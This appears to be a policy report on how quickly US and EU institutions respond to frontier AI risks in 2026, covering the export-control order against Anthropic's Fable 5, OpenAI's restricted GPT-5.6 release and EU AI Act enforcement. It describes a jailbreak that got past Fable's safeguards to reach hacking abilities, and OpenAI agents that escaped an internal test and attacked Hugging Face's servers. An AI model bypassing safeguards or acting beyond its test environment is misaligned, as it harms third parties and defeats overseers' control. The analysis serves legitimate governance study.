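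A scandal in the autumn of 2026 showed how quickly this route can open. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Within about a month, Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding limits on chip exports to the 2027 defence bill. Members could take the language for those limits from at least four existing bills. The FRONTIER Act also had a text, but it had neither a bill nearing passage to carry it nor the support of both parties' leaders.

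A small part of it might fit into a defence bill more easily than the whole. A duty to report incidents takes only a few pages and gives negotiators less to object to than a new audit system that overrides state laws. Wiblin suggests using a must-pass bill to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Senators have also proposed additions, including an amendment in the Congressional Record by the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks on cooperation against AI security risks. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means it is waiting for a senator to call it up, not that it was rejected.

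### The case for not hurrying

Johnson said on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 13 September that AI legislation could not be rushed. The history of Trahan's bill partly supports him. If Congress had passed the bill as drafted in June, the law would have exempted rich companies without revenue and overridden more state law than Public Knowledge could accept. Such mistakes are hard to fix, because a correction has to get past the same committees, the same 60-vote rule and possibly a veto. A law that expires after a few years would reduce that risk, because Congress would have to revisit it.

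But careful work does not explain the whole delay. The sponsors did most of their revising in seven weeks. The bill then sat in committee for the rest of the summer without the hearing at which members would have examined it.

Trump argues that regulation would hurt innovation and let China catch up, and on 14 September he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into bankruptcy. The question is fair, since a company that asks to be regulated may expect the rules to hurt its rivals more. His administration does not oppose all federal AI law. In March it asked Congress for uniform rules that would override burdensome state laws and rely on existing agencies (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

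The worry about China is a good reason to be careful with any measure that stops American companies from training models while Chinese companies continue, but a much weaker reason to oppose incident reports, which take little time compared with training a model. If Trump is right to distrust the companies' motives, that is a reason for outsiders to check their safety claims.

### Faster acts that bind less

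Members of Congress can respond within days when the response has no legal force. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down. Lieu had helped lead the commission that rejected the June draft. In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. Neither the bill nor the caucus yet imposes any obligation on companies.

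The executive branch moved faster than Congress after the Mythos warning. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that by early May the administration was considering requiring government clearance before some frontier models could be released, and that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared this to drug approval. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June made government review voluntary.

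On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators based inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him, and Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

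Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Those terms do not set a pace for development, which was Amodei's main concern. The accord is also voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised embedded evaluators before the signing, so the presence of evaluators there would not be evidence that the accord changed anything.

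On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new body on superintelligence, Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The White House also has a framework for evaluating models, and companies have made further promises in a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody has said which agency checks whether companies keep these promises, or what counts as breaking them.

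Cato also doubts that they are really voluntary. Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's superintelligence task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls, as it did in June, on a company that does not "cooperate". A threat like that can change what a company does within days, so it may achieve more than the accord's text. But a company cannot tell in advance what it must do to avoid punishment, and it has no published decision to challenge in court. Congress's slowness leaves room for such pressure, because no statute sets out what the government may demand.

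The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can already make companies hand over documents. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Cato connects the inquiry to the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If Axios is right, that public warning did not prompt the inquiry. An inquiry can establish facts, but it does not stop a dangerous test in progress.

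### After the signature

A law can be signed long before developers have to comply with it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027, more than twelve months later. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow about eightfold in that time. When Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview in April 2026, New York could not yet enforce the act.

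In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which aims to increase transparency in the largest AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The state constitution gives the legislature up to 30 days to send a bill to the governor, who then has 60 days to act on it. An Illinois bill passed before June takes effect on the following 1 January unless it names another date, so by default SB 315's first requirements would apply about seven months after the vote.

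Companies need some of this time to write safety plans and hire auditors, and the state has to find staff to read the results. Reporting an incident takes less preparation, so a legislature could make that requirement take effect as soon as the bill is signed and give companies longer to meet the others.

A federal law could cause further delay. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the July bill for giving nearly all the work to a new under secretary without mentioning the existing testing centre. If the law displaced state rules before the new office was ready, developers could temporarily have to file fewer reports than before it passed. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready.

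## The June 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department went from a warning to a binding order in about a day, while Congress was still working through its first draft of a frontier AI law. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own software.

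Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They told Anthropic, but the government heard about it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

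| Date (Eastern time) | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | −3 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak | −1 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials demand that Anthropic take the models down (according to an Anthropic source) | 0 |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | 0 |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users everywhere lose access | 0 |
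| 23 June | A customer sues the government | 11 |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order | 18 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | 19 |

The one-day count starts with Jassy's call, but it could arguably start earlier. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations that would get Mythos, and later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this damaged trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. So some officials probably had the measure in mind before anyone found the jailbreak, and a government that had not already considered export controls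 might have taken longer.

### The 90 minutes' notice

Several accounts say that Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice. The figure comes from an Anthropic source, who told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) gives the same figure, citing a source familiar with Anthropic who may be the same person.

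Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, gives the letter's arrival time as 5:21 p.m. but mentions no deadline or earlier call. The two accounts are consistent if the 90-minute deadline was set by telephone. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived. Users lost access nine hours after the call and more than four and a half hours after the letter. The order itself took effect immediately, with no legal notice period.

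Sources disagree about whether Anthropic had any warning before 1 p.m. The Anthropic source said officials gave no details of the threat, and Fortune's source said the government had never raised a threat before. But an official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* relays a Reuters report that the effort lasted about 24 hours and involved Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House cyber director Sean Cairncross.

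The two sides also disagree about the weeks before the launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection. A commentary in Lawfare cites an official who said the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic refused. A procedure requiring officials to state their concerns in writing would have produced a dated record of who told whom, which would settle most of this disagreement.

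### How an "is informed" letter works

American export controls mostly work through published regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) specifies which goods, software and technology companies need a licence to export. US agencies ordinarily make regulations through notice-and-comment, in which they publish a draft and consider the public's replies before the rule takes effect.

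An "is informed" letter avoids that wait. The export regulations let BIS tell one company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a specified export. Because BIS is applying an existing clause to one company rather than writing a general rule, it does not publish a draft, and the requirement binds at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Those letters concerned particular buyers, whereas the one to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

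BIS also sent the letter without an interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, confirmed this to a House committee in July and said the letter did not need one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments therefore had no formal say in whether Anthropic needed a licence, but they would have had a say in whether it got one, because they review export licence applications.

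The power alone does not explain the speed. At the same hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked Kessler why BIS had not acted on an October 2025 letter in which four committee chairmen named high-risk sectors, including undersea cables, for action under a different power. That letter was about nine months old by then, whereas the Fable jailbreak had the personal attention of two cabinet secretaries.

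### The two provisions

Rozenshtein and Just Security had to infer the order's legal basis in their first analyses because the government had not released the letter. Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. The letter showed that Lutnick had relied on two provisions.

The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

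The regulation's trigger differs considerably from what worried officials. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis to concerns about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on those concerns. Under Lutnick's order, a German engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's head office would have needed a licence because of a rule about intelligence services in countries such as China.

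On 18 June four House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Lieu, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They pointed out that the next paragraph of the same section of the statute requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology, and asked on what basis it had skipped these steps. Kessler later answered that an "is informed" letter needs no interagency review, which addresses the regulation but not obviously the statute.

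### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions apply only if there is an export, re-export or transfer. Sending an item abroad is an export. So is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But a Fable user never receives the model, only answers to questions sent over the internet to a computer that Anthropic controls.

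Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control.

- The model's weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would reach only the staff who work with them, possibly including people needed to fix the jailbreak.
- Some of the model's answers might count as technology, because the regulations define that word to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. To cut off all answers on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not hold back the dangerous ones.
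- Access to the running model is what users actually lost, and it is the hardest of the three to call an export.

Much of the case against the third reading comes from BIS's own statements. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not amount to releasing it.

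The department's best reply is that access might give away the technology after all through distillation, in which a rival puts an enormous number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Regulators exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. The analogy is imperfect, since Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities through distillation. But because distillation takes so many questions, the department's argument supports a limit on bulk use better than a ban on a single user in Toronto.

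In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of American technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The House vote does not settle what existing law means, but a court would probably consider it.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least facially plausible" three days after the order, before anyone had published the letter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He doubted the order's statutory basis. He also doubted that it could survive a First Amendment challenge, because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

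No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and asking the court to strike it down. The department withdrew the order a week later, and Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion then dropped the case. An order can do a lot of damage in 18 days and still end before a court examines it. The next company to receive such a letter will face the same legal uncertainty.

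### Two accounts of the weakness

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on technology, gave the government's version the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Sacks described the result as an operable cyberweapon. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration acted "reluctantly".

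Anthropic said that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the model what any defender would ask.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's tests of the report's findings. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

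These tests are the most detailed public evidence, and they support Anthropic on the narrow question of what Amazon's researchers had found. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The tests also cover only the flaws in the report, and a technique that works on easy flaws may work on harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but officials could hardly have established that in a day.

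Sacks may still be right that Amodei refused to act. According to Reuters, Amodei argued that the problem was limited, which is consistent with a refusal. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, so a fix was possible, though surely not within 90 minutes. The company could have paused Fable for a weekend while its staff and government staff read the report together. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

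The two sides were using different tests, so better facts would not have ended the disagreement. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking*, distinguishes an added-risk test, based on whether a model lets an attacker do something that other tools do not, from a capability test, based only on whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence works under the added-risk test but is irrelevant under the capability test. There is a serious argument for the capability test, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. It is also easier to apply in a hurry because officials need not know what every rival model can do. But it covers nearly every frontier model, and the government restricted only Anthropic's. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos.

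### What the speed cost

Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The government did not publish the letter either. The administration had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to break with the company. The lack of published reasons hurt the government as well as Anthropic, because outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order was motivated by security or a grudge.

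Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers have tested the original and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is unclear what the evaluation on 12 June found, unless it required perfect safeguards. Press accounts suggest that officials at one point wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

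Because the order stated no standard, it also didn't state what would get it lifted. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", with no sunset (a date on which it would lapse unless renewed). Technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday. The House members' twelve questions included what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted and who would decide.

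The order was also much broader than the concern behind it. The jailbreak affected Fable, but Lutnick included Mythos 5, which was never open to the public and whose users had access specifically to find vulnerabilities. He barred citizens of allied countries as well as adversaries, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, Americans lost access too. Lutnick exempted the foreign staff after two weeks, though that decision does not seem to have required so much time to study.

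The order was also too narrow. Lutnick had power over exports, so he restricted foreigners' access. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could lawfully have kept access to the model and the jailbreak. A power written for dangerous AI systems would presumably apply to the dangerous function, whoever was using it.

Export law gave BIS a public alternative. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could describe the technical features that concern it and add them to 0Y521, a temporary category of its control list. Every developer could then see which features were controlled. This would have taken longer than a day, but an emergency letter with a short expiry date could have applied in the meantime.

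### What the order achieved

Anthropic took both models offline within five hours of receiving the letter, which is about as fast as a government can hope for. Whether the shutdown made anyone safer depends on which account of the jailbreak is right. If Anthropic's tests are sound, an attacker could still have found the same flaws that night using any of half a dozen other models.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable stayed in place. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

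In return Anthropic made three commitments, as the law firm that represented Legion explains in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

- Government testers get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
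- The company tells officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard.

Some of this would have happened anyway. Anthropic says the list includes existing work as well as new proposals, and the company had been cooperating with the government on testing for nearly two years. The clearest direct result is the new filter, which also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one.

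Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm argued the case against the order, so it is not neutral, but it quotes the text in which Lutnick reserves this right.

The episode also pushed the companies towards a common measure of jailbreak severity, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily someone else could find the technique. A government could use the score to decide how to respond, issuing an immediate order if it is high and opening discussions with the company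 if it is low. Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials would want to help write the scale, because the companies drafting it sell the models.

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later published its own draft law.

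### The request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the order, the government delayed the full release of another frontier model without issuing a formal order. OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for about a month. In late June the administration asked the company to release the model to a small group of customers first, and OpenAI did so on 26 June. The government had to approve each customer, and there were about 20 at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The full release followed in July.

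| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Letter imposing a licence requirement | Informal request |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Earlier contact about the concern | Disputed, a day at most | About a month of previews |
| Who had access at first | Nobody | About 20 approved partners |
| Penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil | None stated |

The request did less damage, mainly because of its timing. Nobody had yet built a business on GPT-5.6, so a delay made future customers wait but did not break anything they were already using. The month of previews also gave officials time to examine the model before deciding, which they did not have with the Fable jailbreak.

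But an informal request leaves even less to challenge than a secret letter. OpenAI had no order to take to court and no legal provision to dispute, and the customers who had to wait had no decision to appeal. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. CNA reported that Sam Altman wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

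It is unclear how much the order against Anthropic influenced OpenAI's compliance. A source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. But OpenAI had not expected restrictions as severe as government approval of each customer, and it accepted them while its main competitor's best model was still offline.

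At the July hearing Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could force the next developer to come forward. The executive order of 2 June expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Kessler answered that developers had now seen what his bureau could do to restrict a model if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary route.

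## The EU AI Act, from proposal to first use of its powers

Kessler's warning to developers was based on export law. The European Union has a statute written for AI models that lets officials keep a dangerous model off the market. Officials could first use that power five years and three months after the first draft of the statute.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have to agree on a text.

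| Stage | Dates | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to ChatGPT | 21 April 2021 to 30 November 2022 | 19 months | Debate over particular uses of AI |
| ChatGPT to entry into force | 30 November 2022 to 1 August 2024 | 20 months | New rules for general-purpose models, then negotiation and formalities |
| Entry into force to duties | 1 August 2024 to 2 August 2025 | 12 months | Time for companies to prepare |
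| Duties to enforcement powers | 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026 | 12 months | A year in which the Commission could not enforce the duties |

The original draft dealt with problems such as facial recognition. National governments agreed their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared, so most of the work on general-purpose models was left to the 2023 negotiations. ChatGPT was not the only reason the process took another 20 months, because Parliament and the governments would have had to negotiate anyway. They reached a deal in December 2023. Legal editing, translation, final votes and publication took nearly eight more months.

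The last two years were a deliberate transition. Experts spent the first year writing the code of practice that tells developers how to comply, and finished it on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began. The reason for the second year is less clear. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms that developers of the most advanced models had to assess and reduce those models' risks during that year, although the Commission could not yet compel them to. In its answers on the Act's timetable, the Commission defends the staggered start as a way to learn from the first rules before applying the rest.

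The lack of powers that year hampered the Commission's response to the warning about Mythos Preview. By May 2026, a month after the warning, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to its own cybersecurity model without being asked. A Commission spokesman would not say whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos. From 2 August it could have demanded access, at least to a model on the EU market.

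### From an alert to a recall

The procedure against a dangerous model has four steps, set out in Articles 90 to 93 of the European Commission's consolidated text. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, carries out most of it.

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, may send the Commission an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. This threshold is low because the experts must give facts and reasons but not proof. The Commission then informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and may investigate. It is free to ignore the alert or to act without one.

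The Commission can use an information request to demand the documents that a developer must keep, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a time limit and mention the possible fines. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. It must consult the Board in either case, but it can investigate a systemic risk without first sending an information request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, with up to as much access as the company's own employees have. They can also make the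 company switch off logs that would record what they are doing. To save time, the Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without advertising for applicants, though the company may object that an evaluator is not independent.

Finally, the Commission may "request" that a company take measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. But a company that fails to comply risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

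| Step | Time limit for the company | Time limit for the Commission | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | None | None | None |
| Information request | Set in each request | None | Optional dialogue |
| Evaluation | Set in each request | None | Optional dialogue; objections to evaluators |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None in the article | None | At least 10 working days, except in urgent cases |
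| Fine | At least 21 days to answer the findings | Five years from the conduct | In writing, up to 50 pages |

The ten working days come from Article 94, which applies the hearing rules of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. If the matter is too urgent to wait, officials can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

The hearings therefore add only about two weeks to a recall and three to a fine. The rest of the time depends on how quickly the Commission chooses to act. Its only fixed deadline is the five-year limit on fines, which restarts with each formal step, up to a maximum of ten years. A determined Commission could complete the whole procedure in weeks, but if it moved slowly, a company or member state that wanted a faster decision could not cite a missed deadline.

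The wording of Article 93 could slow down the milder measures. The Commission can order a company to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU without evaluating the model. This power does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. Before ordering a safety fix, the Commission must complete an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal only has to be necessary and appropriate, so the text, read literally, makes it easier to remove a model than to fix it. A court would presumably still expect strong evidence before it accepted a removal, so withdrawing a model would not be much faster.

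### The interim order

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation gives the Commission a faster route than the articles on alerts, evaluations and measures. It lets the Commission order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. Officials need only find that the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act (a prima facie finding).

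Unusually, this pre-legislated power comes from a regulation that the Commission itself adopted, on 20 July 2026. It did so under clauses of the Act that tell it to work out "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines. A company could argue that a power to block a product before a full investigation is more than a detail, and that only Parliament and the Council can grant it. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that an interim order only does so sooner. The regulation took effect on 10 August, so the Commission could not issue interim orders during the first eight days of its enforcement powers.

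The order resembles the June letter to Anthropic in that Article 5 sets no date on which an interim measure lapses. It is better designed in other respects, because officials have to identify an apparent breach of a published law about AI, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Requiring an apparent breach also makes the power narrower. If a model turns out to be dangerous even though its developer has followed every rule, the Commission has no breach on which to base the order.

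### The Hugging Face attack under the Act

The Commission could not have used its enforcement powers when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because those powers began 20 days after the attack ended. The Official Journal published the implementing regulation on 21 July, the same day OpenAI admitted responsibility.

| Date | Step | Days since OpenAI's admission |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin | 12 |
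| By 26 August | The Commission sends its first information requests | 36 |
| 9 October | It names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients | 80 |
| 6 November | It sends both companies further questions about the incidents | 108 |
| 9 November | It is still analysing the replies to the first requests | 111 |

The exact date of the first requests is uncertain. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but they must have gone out by 26 August, when Borak (2026) reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

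Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests from the Commission. One, about security, outside testing and monitoring, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other, largely about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The safety inquiry may therefore have been smaller than press reports of more than 30 companies facing questions suggest. The Commission named no recipients at first. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told European news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among them (finanzen.at's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

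A binding request for information counts as a response under the definition used for the other cases, because the company must answer or risk a fine. Brussels therefore responded 36 days after the admission and 24 days after it gained the power, which is quick for an office using a new law. But the requests did not stop any tests.

Some of the delay came from trying the voluntary route first. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. Virkkunen told Portuguese reporters that the Commission's questions of 6 November were more specific than the August ones. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission now wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which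 models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. It is hard to see why officials could not have asked for all these basic facts in August.

Virkkunen said that nobody had complete information. The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, she said, but the Commission had learned of some from the press, and developers were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as investigating the two companies, but in November she still spoke of opening investigations as a possible next step.

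#### Whether the Act covers a test that escapes

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Many lawyers think the attack falls outside the Act because OpenAI was running an internal test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reproduces a statement from a Commission official who disagreed. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official believed had happened at Hugging Face.

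This reading has some merit. The exemption is meant to let researchers experiment without paperwork, and nobody intended it to cover experiments on another company's live servers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not plan such a test, but its agents were operating in the real world.

The lawyers' reading more closely follows the structure of the Act, which imposes duties on companies that place a model on the EU market. Breaking into a customer's or a competitor's server does not offer the model to anyone, however much damage it does. On the Commission's reading, an exempt test would become covered because of something the developer neither intended nor noticed. No court has ruled on which reading is correct.

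Even if the Commission is right, its strongest measures are poorly suited to unreleased models. A company cannot withdraw or recall a model it has never released, and an order to keep the model off the market would still let the company test it. In July, officials would have needed an order to stop the tests until OpenAI had fixed its containment. They could perhaps achieve this by requesting mitigation measures after an evaluation. An interim order might be quicker, and it can include measures other than keeping a model off the market, but the Commission would then have to defend both its reading of the exemption and its new power in the same court case.

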